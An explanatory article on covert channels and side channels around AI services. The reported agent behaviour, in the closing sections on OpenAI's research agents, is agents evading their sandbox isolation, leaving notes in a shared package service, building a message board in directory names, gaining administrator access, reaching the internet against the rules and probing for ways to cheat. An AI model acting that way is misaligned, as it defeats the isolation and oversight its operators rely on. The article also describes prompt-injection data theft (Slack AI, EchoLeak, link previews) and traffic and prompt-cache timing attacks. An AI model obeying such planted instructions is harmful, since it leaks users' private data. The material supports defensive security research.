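In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that agents in separate virtual machines exchanged synthetic secrets through cache timing during a red-team test, a company's attack on its own defences to find weaknesses.

The agents were told to communicate. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, a security newsletter, wrote that they "were instructed to exchange synthetic secrets", and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reported that they got around the containment "when asked". According to 凤凰网's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, most of the related tests also either pointed the agents to a type of channel or gave them a protocol for using it. In one other test, the agents got only a fairly broad list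 of weaknesses and constructed a channel themselves. This is decent evidence that the agents could communicate across the barrier, but very little evidence about whether they would try to without being asked.

The sender and receiver cooperated, so the exchange most closely matches a covert channel. The match is imperfect because the isolation was supposed to prevent such messages, but the researchers had asked for them. The agents therefore weren't disobeying anyone. The same exchange during an ordinary task, against the operator's rules, would fit the CNSSI definition without this complication.

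Accounts of the test used both terms. Trent referred to covert communication channels and, in the next paragraph, to cache timing "as a side channel". The second term reasonably describes the hardware, since the delays are a by-product that can reveal what another program is doing, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that one agent stole a secret from the other. 虎嗅网 explicitly distinguished attackers who use Spectre to infer secrets from two agents that actively worked together.

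The distinction affects what an operator should do. Tom's Hardware warned that a hijacked agent on a shared cloud server could, in theory, pass data to another program on the same machine without being detected by network monitoring. The carefully written encryption software that would have protected OpenSSL's key wouldn't prevent this. The operator would have to run the agent and the other program on separate hardware, or at least divide the cache between them and check what else they share.

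## What an outsider can learn from an AI service's traffic and timing

The agents in OpenAI's red-team test used cache timing to send each other messages on purpose. An AI service can also leak information that no program inside it is deliberately sending, and exploiting such a leak is a side-channel attack in the strict sense. The leak might reveal what somebody asked a chatbot or what job a company has given its agents. Some attackers watch encrypted traffic as it crosses the network, while others send the service their own requests and time the replies.

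### Why a streamed reply leaks

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most chatbots stream the reply, sending each token, or a few together, as soon as the model produces it, so the user doesn't have to wait for the whole answer.

The encryption methods that protect most web traffic hide a message's text but add only a constant to its size. Someone who can see the packets, such as an internet provider or another person on the same Wi-Fi network, can't read the words but can often work out how long each one is, and can measure the gap before it. As with the password check that leaked its timing, this information gets out even though the encryption is working properly.

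The gaps are informative partly because of speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a quick method guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. Predictable text therefore tends to arrive in bigger bursts than surprising text. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, a February 2026 post on the blog Schneier on Security, reproduces the abstract of a study of this pattern. The researchers could tell which of 50 prompts a user had sent with over 75% accuracy for all four versions of the shortcut they tried. When they made the model's wording more random, accuracy for one version fell to 24%, still above the 2% expected from guessing.

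Token lengths can reveal the text of a response as well as its topic. Many texts fit the same lengths. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) pointed out that English offers nearly 800,000 ways to fill two blanks in a sentence with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. But most of those make little sense in context, and chatbots tend to reuse phrases. Weiss and colleagues trained language models to guess the text from the lengths and the preceding sentence. The models accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%.

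At the time, many services sent tokens one at a time without padding. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, began adding text of random length to each token. Sending several tokens together also seemed a reasonable defence, because it hides their individual lengths.

### The Whisper Leak study

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could still learn a conversation's topic when a service groups its tokens. Their imagined attacker, perhaps a government or an internet provider, only wants to know which users are asking about a certain sensitive subject, so they didn't try to recover any text.

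The researchers tested 28 models from major providers with a question about the legality of money laundering. They had a language model write 100 versions of the question, such as whether money laundering is ever legal, and sent each version to every model 100 times. For background, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora once each. They added random extra spaces so that no two prompts were identical, because a service might answer a repeated prompt sooner if it had stored the earlier one.

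The researchers kept only the packet sizes and the time gaps between packets from each reply. They then trained three kinds of classifier to separate the money-laundering questions from the rest. One used decision trees and two used neural networks. In each trial they held back 20 of the 100 phrasings for testing, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by memorizing the replies to particular sentences.

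Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the subject, and recall is the share of conversations about the subject that the attacker flags. McDonald and Bar Or combined both into one score, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and around 50% for guessing in this test. The best classifier scored above 98% on 12 of the 28 models. (The paper's text gives 17, but its detailed results don't support that.) The lowest score was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's Nova models, and three of Google's Gemini models scored between 81.9% and 84.0%.

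Packet sizes usually revealed more than the time gaps between packets. For Mistral Large, which sent one token at a time, sizes alone gave a score that rounded to 100%, while gaps alone gave at most 64.3%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at a time, gaps revealed slightly more than sizes.

A high score isn't enough for surveillance, because conversations about any one subject are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering and an attacker wrongly flags 1% of the others, the attacker gets about 100 false alarms for every real case. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a rate of one relevant conversation in 10,000. They estimated that for 17 models an attacker could catch 20% of the relevant conversations without false alarms, and that for eight of those models the attacker could catch half.

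The "100%" precision deserves some suspicion because the published figures imply that each test used only about 2,300 background conversations. One false alarm in 2,300 is the same rate as 4.3 in 10,000. If one conversation in 10,000 is a real case and an attacker catches half of the real cases, there would be 0.5 correct flags for every 4.3 wrong ones. A single false alarm in the test would therefore lower precision from 100% to about 10.5%, which is the paper's figure for four of the models. Having no false alarms in 2,300 conversations is impressive, but it doesn't establish that there would be none in 10,000. Microsoft's public account of the work, *Whisper Leak* (2025), includes the caveat that these precision figures are projections from limited data.

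The background questions also ranged widely, from rainbows to coding courses. A question about tax evasion might produce a reply much more like one about money laundering, and the study didn't test how well a classifier separates the two. But McDonald and Bar Or thought a real attacker could do better than they did. Their classifiers kept improving as they collected more data for one model, and an attacker could also combine several conversations from the same user.

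### What padding and grouping cost

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had deployed fixes by August, and Mistral followed in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI's fix adds a field of random text of varying length to each piece of the streamed reply. Microsoft copied it, and Mistral did something similar.

The researchers measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, a model that was both highly vulnerable and unusually hard to protect.

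| Defence | Attacker's score before | Attacker's score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each piece of the reply | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
| Send tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | The reply appears in jerks |
| Insert fake packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

Even improvements that look this small can matter when the subject is rare, because a few extra false alarms can far outnumber the correct flags. McDonald and Bar Or judged that adding random text probably removes the practical risk from current attack techniques. Grouping worked much better on most of the other models they tried, and they didn't know why GPT-4o mini was different.

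In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of building a chatbot application and found full defences in only one. In tests on medical and legal applications, they recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation, including the user's side. They assumed an attacker with a big advantage, who could use the same application beforehand and collect thousands of sample conversations on the same narrow range of subjects. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model often can't add padding, because that would require changing the format in which the reply arrives. A user may therefore have little protection even if the company behind the model defends its own chatbot well.

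The most thorough defence is to send packets of equal size at equal intervals, whatever the model is doing. Like Lampson's proposal to hold a machine's load to a fixed pattern, this wastes capacity. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) cites earlier work on web browsing in which such schemes needed over 100% extra bandwidth. The service would also have to keep sending after a short answer ends, or the total length would still leak. Turning off streaming hides the lengths of individual tokens but still reveals the total length. Microsoft suggested it as one option for worried users, along with avoiding sensitive subjects on untrusted networks.

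### What an agent's traffic reveals

When an agent searches the web, runs code or calls another service, each step differs in how long it takes and how much data it moves. Image generation, for instance, may produce a short description, then a pause, then a large burst of data. Plain text from a chatbot flows much more evenly.

In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used these patterns to distinguish five kinds of agent behaviour with 94.1% accuracy and to identify which of 50 specialized agents someone was using with 86.7% accuracy. Using an agent for diagnosing diseases or debugging code suggests something about the user. For 3,306 simulated users, their top three guesses from 12 occupational groups included the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with about a quarter for random guesses if the groups were equally common. The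 figure for 49 real people was 69.1%, but it relied on their stated agent preferences, so it is weaker evidence about what an eavesdropper could do.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They recorded a few thousand runs in which two to five agents worked together on a task. The tasks fell into ten categories, including bargaining, bug fixing, contract analysis and clinical reasoning, with 15 tasks in each. The observer could see the size, direction and timing of the packets between the agents and their language model, but none of the messages between the agents.

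A classifier picked the right category about 85% of the time when the agents all talked to each other and 86% when a central planner coordinated them, compared with 10% for guessing. With traffic from only one agent, accuracy fell to 66.5% and 78%, respectively. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all information about sizes and volumes, the classifier still reached 54% and 58.7% using the timing of the work, so padding every packet wouldn't have solved the problem. Accuracy dropped to 52% when they trained the classifier on one kind of team and tested it on the other, which suggests it had partly learned how the team was organized.

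This is good evidence that the task affects the traffic, but the experiment favoured the attacker. The classifier only had to choose among ten categories it had been trained on, and the researchers assumed the observer could tell where each job began and ended. All the agents used the same small model on the researchers' own server. An eavesdropper on a busy company network would have to deal with unfamiliar tasks, several models and a lot of unrelated traffic.

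A research agent that runs its model on the user's own computer doesn't send the model's replies across the internet, but it still has to visit websites. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, found that such agents visited 70 to 140 domains for each query. An internet provider can often see the domain names even when it can't see the pages. If an agent contacts several clinics and a support forum within a few minutes, the user's question isn't hard to guess. The researchers recovered over 73% of what the prompts asked for and the subject knowledge in them, by a measure they designed themselves. They assumed the user had no VPN or encrypted address lookups, either of which would hide some of this information. Decoy searches and a preference for less revealing sites made the attack 29% less effective on average and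 barely reduced the agent's usefulness. Calling this a side channel stretches the term slightly, because the agent has to give out a site's address to reach it, which makes the address less of a by-product than the time between packets.

The observer may also have a right to watch the traffic. *ANT* (2026), a dataset of agent traffic, is intended to help organizations identify and govern the agents on their networks without reading what users write. An employer that does this uses the same side channel as an eavesdropper, but whether it is an attack depends on whose rules apply. This method isn't very convenient for employers. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), it needs a recording point on the network and separate training for each agent and provider, and it gives only a probability, without identifying the user or program responsible.

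### Delays from a shared prompt cache

An attacker who can't see anyone's traffic may still learn something by using the service. A model has to process the whole prompt before it can answer, which takes longer for long prompts. Many services store the processed form of a prompt for some time. If another prompt begins with exactly the same text, the service can skip processing that text again, so the first token of the reply arrives sooner.

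Prompt caching, in which a service reuses its processing of text it has recently received, leaks information for much the same reason as a processor cache. Suppose an attacker has a copy of a leaked contract and suspects that somebody is asking a chatbot about it. The attacker sends the chatbot the contract and times the reply. If the reply comes unusually fast, and the service shares its cache between customers, then someone has probably sent the same text recently, though the attacker doesn't learn who.

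Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, checked 17 commercial providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They used their own accounts as both victim and attacker, so they didn't need anyone else's prompts. In the main tests, the victim account sent 5,000 random letters. The attacker account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and measured the delay. For comparison, it also sent new random prompts. The researchers collected 250 delays of each kind.

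If the service has no cache, the delays for repeated and new prompts should follow the same distribution. The researchers checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. F(t) is the share of repeated prompts answered within time t, and G(t) is the share of new ones. The test statistic is D = max over t of F(t) − G(t). If 60% of the repeated prompts but only 10% of the new ones are answered within 0.3 seconds, and the gap is never larger, D is 0.5. With 250 delays in each set, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance is roughly e^(−250D²), or about 10^−27.

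Gu and colleagues required a probability below 10^−8, which means a D of at least about 0.27, or slightly more after they corrected for running several tests. This strict threshold makes false accusations very unlikely, but the audit could miss a cache that saves little time. For example, DeepSeek stored prompts, but the audit found no measurable difference in its delays.

Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Perplexity, shared at least one cache among all customers. OpenAI's shared cache was for a model that turns text into lists of numbers for searching. For their chat models, OpenAI and Anthropic shared stored prompts only within a customer's organization. The delay works the same way there, but both companies' documentation described the sharing, and the researchers didn't count it as a vulnerability.

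After the researchers reported their findings in October 2024, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its shared cache before the paper came out.

Gu and colleagues could not read anyone's prompt this way. An attacker could in principle guess the text one token at a time, as with the password, but a single wrong token ruins every later guess, and they couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token. The attacker also can't simply repeat a measurement, because sending a guess puts it in the cache. The danger seems greater for forms and templates, where the attacker already knows most of the text and needs to guess only a name or a number.

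The delay is easier to see on some services than on others. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that longer matching text and larger models made it easier to detect, while heavy load could hide it almost completely. Gu and colleagues had found no clear effect of model size. The results could differ because Pennas and colleagues controlled the hardware, whereas a commercial provider may run its larger models on more powerful machines.

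### What separate caches cost

The simplest fix is to give each user a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expected this to keep many of the speed benefits, because two people rarely write long prompts that start with the same text. That is probably right for prompts people write themselves. But many applications and agents put the same long instructions before every request, and with separate caches the service has to process those instructions again for each user.

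*Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) measured how much less work a system can handle when it separates caches by account. It handled 95% as much as one with a fully shared cache, or 80% in a test where more of the repeated text came from different accounts. Pennas and colleagues tried to avoid some of this loss by sharing text until several users reuse it in a suspicious way, then isolating it. Compared with separating every user, their system reused up to 70% more stored text and cut delays by up to 30%. But *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) found that the marks this system uses to track who owns the text create a new leak.

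Commercial services now generally limit cache sharing to an account, workspace or organization. This limit relies on everyone inside the account being able to trust everyone else, and agents make that assumption less safe. An agent may send requests that nobody reviews, and a malicious web page could contain instructions to test what else is in the account's cache. In an experiment with account-level caches, an attacker inside the account picked the victim's prompt out of eight candidates 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Some resellers also put many unrelated customers under one account.

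The service could instead share the cache and delay fast replies until they look like slow ones. Random delays do this badly. In Sun and Xiao's tests on an otherwise idle machine, the average delay had to be 9 to 16 times the time saved before the attacker's advantage fell to 0.1. (The advantage is the chance of answering "stored" when the text is stored, minus the chance of answering "stored" when it isn't.)

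A more basic difficulty is that a customer who gets a faster reply because of somebody else's prompt can notice the difference. Sun and Xiao proved that if the allowed advantage is ε and k other accounts wrote the stored text, the benefit to a customer with limited requests is at most of order kε. When ε is zero, the customer gets no benefit, and only the provider can gain, by doing less computing while customers wait as long as they would have without the stored text.

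Their *Isonomy* system is designed to do roughly that. It predicts when a reply would have started if other people's text hadn't been in the cache, and holds the first token until about then. It handled 98% as much work as an unprotected shared cache, which is better than giving each account its own cache. But it only suits services where customers can't detect how busy the machines are with other people's requests, because skipping work for one request can also speed up those waiting behind it. Tests on the services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google found no such effect beyond measurement noise. Where a provider can't rule it out, separate caches are safer, though slower.

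## An assistant made to leak data through link previews

An attacker who can give orders to an AI assistant may have an easier job than an eavesdropper who must infer private data from measurements of encrypted packets, because the assistant can read the data and write it out in full. The attacker then needs a way to get the text out of the company, and link previews, a common feature of messaging apps, can provide one.

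### How a hidden instruction gets data out

A language model receives everything as text, including its developer's instructions, the user's question and any emails or web pages it has looked up. It has no reliable way to tell which instructions in that text it should follow. An attacker can therefore try to take control of the model by putting instructions where it will read them, which is known as prompt injection. The injection is "indirect" when the instructions are in something the model looks up. A program that expects a date can reject anything else, but ordinary language has no fixed form to check against, as *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out.

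Suppose an assistant with access to an employee's messages reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction to include a link in its answer, with private data from the messages in the link's address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a link sends the whole address to the website, and that websites commonly log the addresses people request. Addresses often contain information for good reasons, such as the words someone typed into a shop's search box. But if the attacker owns the website, they can read the private data in their own log.

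A cautious user might not open the link, but many messaging apps fetch the page automatically to show a preview with its title and a picture. The app requests the same address that a click would, so the data leaves as soon as the assistant posts its answer. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack, although the user generally has to ask the assistant something first.

### PromptArmor's public test

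PromptArmor, a company that monitors the AI products its customers use, published *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* in February 2026. It set up a website where people could test their own combination of app and agent. If an app previewed an address on that site, the site recorded the request and any data in it. Visitors could report which agent had written the link, or that a combination had produced no preview.

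Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, was affected most often, according to Rankiteo's *Telegram, Microsoft and Slack*, which relays coverage by The Register. Discord with OpenClaw, then a popular agent, and Slack with Cursor's Slackbot were also affected. Anthropic's Claude in Slack and OpenClaw in WhatsApp seemed less vulnerable. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw in Telegram was exposed under its default settings.

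Slack and OpenClaw each appear on both sides of that list, so knowing only the app or only the agent isn't enough to tell whether data will leak. The ranking deserves less weight because volunteers chose what to test. Teams may have come first partly because more of them tried it. The logs also recorded only whether an app fetched an address, so they don't show how often a hidden instruction would get the agent to write one.

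PromptArmor didn't report a fix by any vendor. It pointed OpenClaw users to a setting that turns off link previews in Telegram, and found that data stopped reaching the test site once previews were off. It also wanted messaging apps to let developers turn off previews for particular chats, and agent developers to use such settings where they exist. In *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews*, Apostol read these recommendations as putting most of the responsibility on the messaging platforms.

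Slack already had such a setting. In August 2024, Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, described the same kind of leak and credited Johann Rehberger with noting that apps posting to Slack could opt out of previews. The risk that PromptArmor called "largely unrecognized" had therefore been public for about eighteen months, but an optional setting is weak protection if developers don't know they need it.

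### Slack's reply that the search was intended

The 2024 discussion followed a report about Slack AI, a feature that answers questions using a workspace's messages. It searched the user's private channels and the workspace's public channels, including ones the user had never joined. In PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, the attacker has an account in the same workspace, creates a public channel with no other members and posts an instruction there. A colleague who has saved an API key (a password-like code for using a service) in a private channel then asks Slack AI for it.

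The assistant found both the key and the attacker's instruction. It replied with a link that supposedly let the colleague log in again, and the link's address contained the key. The key would leak only if the colleague clicked the link. The attack would have been hard to trace, because the answer cited only the colleague's private channel as its source.

PromptArmor reported this to Slack on 14 August. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information in PromptArmor's first video was in a public channel, and that letting all members search public channels, whether or not they had joined them, was "intended behavior."

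Slack was right about the search. Companies make channels public so that employees can find what is in them, and a search that skipped every channel the user hadn't joined would be much less useful. The video also showed a reference to a public channel, so a reviewer could easily have thought the user had just found something they were allowed to see. PromptArmor praised Slack's security team for responding quickly and acknowledged that the whole industry misunderstood prompt injection.

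Slack (2024) announced that it had deployed a patch on 20 August, the day it said the report came out, and that it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. It said the problem arose under "very limited and specific circumstances". That was fair for the attack PromptArmor had tested, which SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* described as the work of an insider. But Slack AI had also started reading uploaded files on 14 August, so an outsider might have needed only to get an employee to upload a document with a hidden instruction. PromptArmor thought this was highly likely to work, but hadn't tested it.

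Slack's reply addressed whether the user was allowed to read the attacker's message, but the report was about how that message could be used to leak the user's key. Checking who may read a planted message is enough in an ordinary search, which only displays it. An assistant may act on the message, using the access of the person who asked the question. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, thought the reply indicated that Slack didn't yet understand the nature or severity of the problem.

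Each feature involved in this kind of leak has a good reason to exist.

| Feature | Why people want it | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Search includes public channels the user hasn't joined | It finds answers elsewhere in the company | A way to put text in front of the assistant |
| The assistant reads the user's private messages | It can answer questions about their own work | Something worth stealing |
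| Answers can contain links | The user can open a source | Somewhere to write the stolen data |
| The app previews links | The user can see where a link leads | A way to send the data without a click |

The attack on Slack AI relied on the first three features and a user's click. Slack intended each feature, but it did not intend for one employee's message to determine where another employee's private key was sent. The payroll program and its printer queue posed the same problem.

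### EchoLeak and the leaks that followed

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider without an account could steal data from Copilot by sending a single email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) described the attack after Microsoft had fixed it. If an employee asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, Copilot could put private data in the address of an image. The employee's app then loaded the image automatically, much as a messaging app loads a preview.

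Microsoft defended against this with a filter that looked for hidden instructions, another that removed outside links from answers, and a rule that the app could load images only from approved sites. The attack got past both filters. It also got around the rule, because the approved sites included a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch pages from other sites. It was reasonable to trust a Microsoft service and useful for that service to fetch outside pages, but the combination let data leave through an approved site.

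Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft deployed a full fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the research.

Similar leaks kept appearing in Microsoft's products. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could email its own user without asking for approval. These emails went only to someone who already had access to the data, but they could contain images from outside websites, so opening one could send data to an attacker. That data could include download links that worked without a login, which would give the attacker the files too.

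In December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, by then called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented them as a sequel to the earlier work. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft fixed all three between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real-world attacks. They still concluded that "too little progress has been made" (quoted in Faisal, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, 2026).

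Researchers found these problems and Microsoft fixed them before anyone was known to have suffered harm, which is how disclosure is supposed to work. But a patch for one route doesn't help much if another combination of features provides a new one, and reviewers can't realistically check every combination because the number grows so quickly. Four features can form 11 combinations of two or more (2^4 − 4 − 1), and 20 features can form 1,048,555.

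A more practical approach is to look for the conditions that make a leak possible. Willison (2025) called these the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A reviewer can check a whole product for all three without listing every combination. Many useful assistants have all three, such as one that reads email and can open web pages.

### What it costs to block the leak

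Designers can try to remove any of the three. They can reduce the exposure to malicious text by keeping messages from outsiders away from private data. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. With such an option on, Copilot may miss a relevant email from a customer.

Blocking the route by which data leaves can be less disruptive. A user who turns off link previews loses only a title and a picture. Restricting an agent to well-known websites is less reliable because many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses, as OpenAI notes.

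OpenAI therefore checks the exact address, and its agents can fetch it automatically only if a separate index has already found it on the public web. That index has no access to users' conversations, so it is very unlikely to contain an address with somebody's private key in it. If the address isn't in the index, the agent looks for another site or the user gets a warning.

This seems a fairly strong defence, since it can work even if the model has followed the hidden instruction. The agent's choice among public addresses could still reveal a little, but much less than an address containing the whole key. OpenAI doesn't claim that the check makes web pages trustworthy or browsing safe in general. The check covers only requests that OpenAI's products make. If a messaging app fetches the preview itself, the app's maker or the agent's developer has to prevent the leak, so PromptArmor had good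 reason to ask both for changes.

### Why this is not a side channel

Judged by the four questions, these attacks differ quite a bit from the timing attacks on AI services. A web request is meant to carry information to a website, and here that information includes the stolen data. The attacker can read a stolen key in the address and doesn't have to infer it from the request's size or timing. Because the data doesn't leak through a by-product of the request, this is data theft through a misused feature, not a side-channel attack in the strict sense.

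Whether the source cooperated is harder to answer. The assistant holds the data and sends it, as Lampson's dishonest service did. But it acts on an outsider's order, unlike agents that send messages on their own initiative, and its user hasn't agreed to this. In effect, prompt injection turns a legitimate assistant into a Trojan horse for one answer. Reddy and Gujral call part of EchoLeak a "covert data exfiltration channel", which is reasonable if "covert" means that the user doesn't notice. In the official vocabulary, the web request is closer to an overt channel carrying forbidden data.

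The attacker violated the policy of the user and their employer, who expect private messages to stay private. The preview itself doesn't have to break any of the messaging app's rules.

The search in Slack and the link previews worked as built. EchoLeak also relied on an ordinary flaw, a filter that failed to remove links it should have removed. In ReLeak, according to AIAIAI.FYI, a documented block on outgoing traffic failed.

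The model's willingness to follow a stranger's instructions is harder to classify. By the test LeMay and colleagues proposed, it looks like a flaw, because users would lose nothing of value if it disappeared. But an assistant often has to act on text that other people wrote, for instance when a user asks it to do what a colleague's email requests. Developers haven't found a dependable way to stop the model from following malicious instructions while still letting it follow legitimate ones. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from a company that sells protection against such attacks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. For now, operators mostly have to treat the problem as a misused feature and decide which useful access or function the assistant can do without.

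## OpenAI's agents and the package service

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages through Artifactory, a service that stores software packages. Unlike the assistants in Slack and Copilot, they weren't following an attacker's instructions. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory so that agents could install software without connecting to public download sites. It meant most of these agents to work alone, each in its own sandbox.

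Two reports published on 26 August 2026 give the fullest account. One is OpenAI's technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines what the agents wrote to each other and how they reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

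### Notes in files

That spring OpenAI was training new research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Some of the tasks were impossible by accident. On 8 May, for example, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to get online through Artifactory and failed, leaving a file there.

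Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent working elsewhere might have the file, so it saved a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It seems to have thought this was unlikely to work, because the reasoning OpenAI published ends with "but likely no".

On 13 May other agents exploring Artifactory began to find notes like this one. They added their own requests, and the collection grew into what OpenAI calls a message board. The shared login OpenAI had given the agents for installing packages also let them save files, so they built the board without exploiting a vulnerability.

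Accounts differ slightly on when this started. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff, speaking at the Black Hat security conference in early August, traced the origins to 7 May. The technical report's list of events begins on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory. The agent left that file behind by accident, and the earliest message OpenAI has identified is the note of 12 May.

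### Warnings before the rebuild

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way into other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counted both episodes among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

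The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the service and took it offline. A rebuilt version went online on 6 July. OpenAI removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the route that agents had used to become administrators, and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect.

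According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the board or what the agents' messages meant. This is a little surprising, since responders had described the board in those terms eight days earlier. The information probably didn't reach the leaders, and OpenAI has acknowledged weaknesses in how it passed on early warnings. The technical report says some signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while OpenAI's public summary from the same day says "should have".

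The repair dealt with a break-in, but thousands of supposedly isolated agents would still share one service. The agents were exchanging messages again within about a day of the tests restarting on 7 July.

### What agents could see before anyone wrote

The July tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each one, the agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and many of the agents ran for days.

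Artifactory caches what its users fetch, and agents could look through that cache. Wijk and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore notice other agents installing packages before any of them meant to communicate. One agent noticed the paths other users had fetched and reasoned that this was important.

This incidental visibility is the closest thing here to a true side channel. An agent installing a package leaves a trace in the cache as a by-product of its work, without intending to communicate. Another agent can infer from the trace that other agents are present, and perhaps what sort of task they have. This resembles the leak from a shared prompt cache, except that the agents could read the names in the cache and didn't have to time anything.

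What they learned was hardly a secret worth stealing, but it told them there was somebody to write to.

Wijk and colleagues add that, as they understand it, Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep users' activity separate or to prevent users from communicating through it. That is reasonable for a service normally used by colleagues who want the same packages, but OpenAI was using it for agents that weren't supposed to know about each other.

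### Messages in directory names

The rebuilt service no longer gave agents the shared login, so they couldn't leave notes in files as they had in May. But the minimal permissions needed to install packages still let them create folders in the cache. Other agents could read the folder names, so an agent could put a message in one.

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. On 8 July it discovered that it could create directories and made several to see whether they would help it cheat. Over the next seven hours it concluded that its task was impossible, because the target program never uses the faulty code's output. It had also noticed that many other agents were using the same Artifactory, and reasoned that some might have the same task or a related one. At about 23:00 UTC it created a directory whose name was a request for ideas.

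OpenAI's timeline dates the first message to 16:01 that day. The two reports may refer to different events, because PHASEONE10841 would have made its first test directories at about 16:00. Some agents had started a smaller board elsewhere in Artifactory about five hours before the main one, apparently without PHASEONE10841 knowing.

Within three hours of the request for ideas, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One newcomer reasoned that the "Shared Artifactory cache is a covert mailbox among agents". PHASEONE10841 apparently didn't realize it had set the example and thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

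The agents soon developed conventions for using the board. Some set up personal mailboxes, which at least two agents seem to have thought of independently. Others announced risky steps in advance so that anyone could object, though one agent allowed only about 40 seconds. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had written them.

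The three stages differ in what the agents could read and in whether anyone meant them to read it.

| Stage | What agents could read | Did the source mean to communicate? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Notes in files | Yes | A shared login that OpenAI had supplied |
| Before the July messages | Traces of packages that others had fetched | No | Ordinary access for installing packages |
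| From 8 July | Messages in directory names | Yes | Ordinary access for installing packages |

### How many agents took part

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. The agents posted over 70,000 messages and files, nearly 60 each on average. About half of these posts shared information or ideas, and a quarter were questions or requests. The figures exclude the boards from May and June and the smaller boards from July. They also cover only a minority of the agents, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands.

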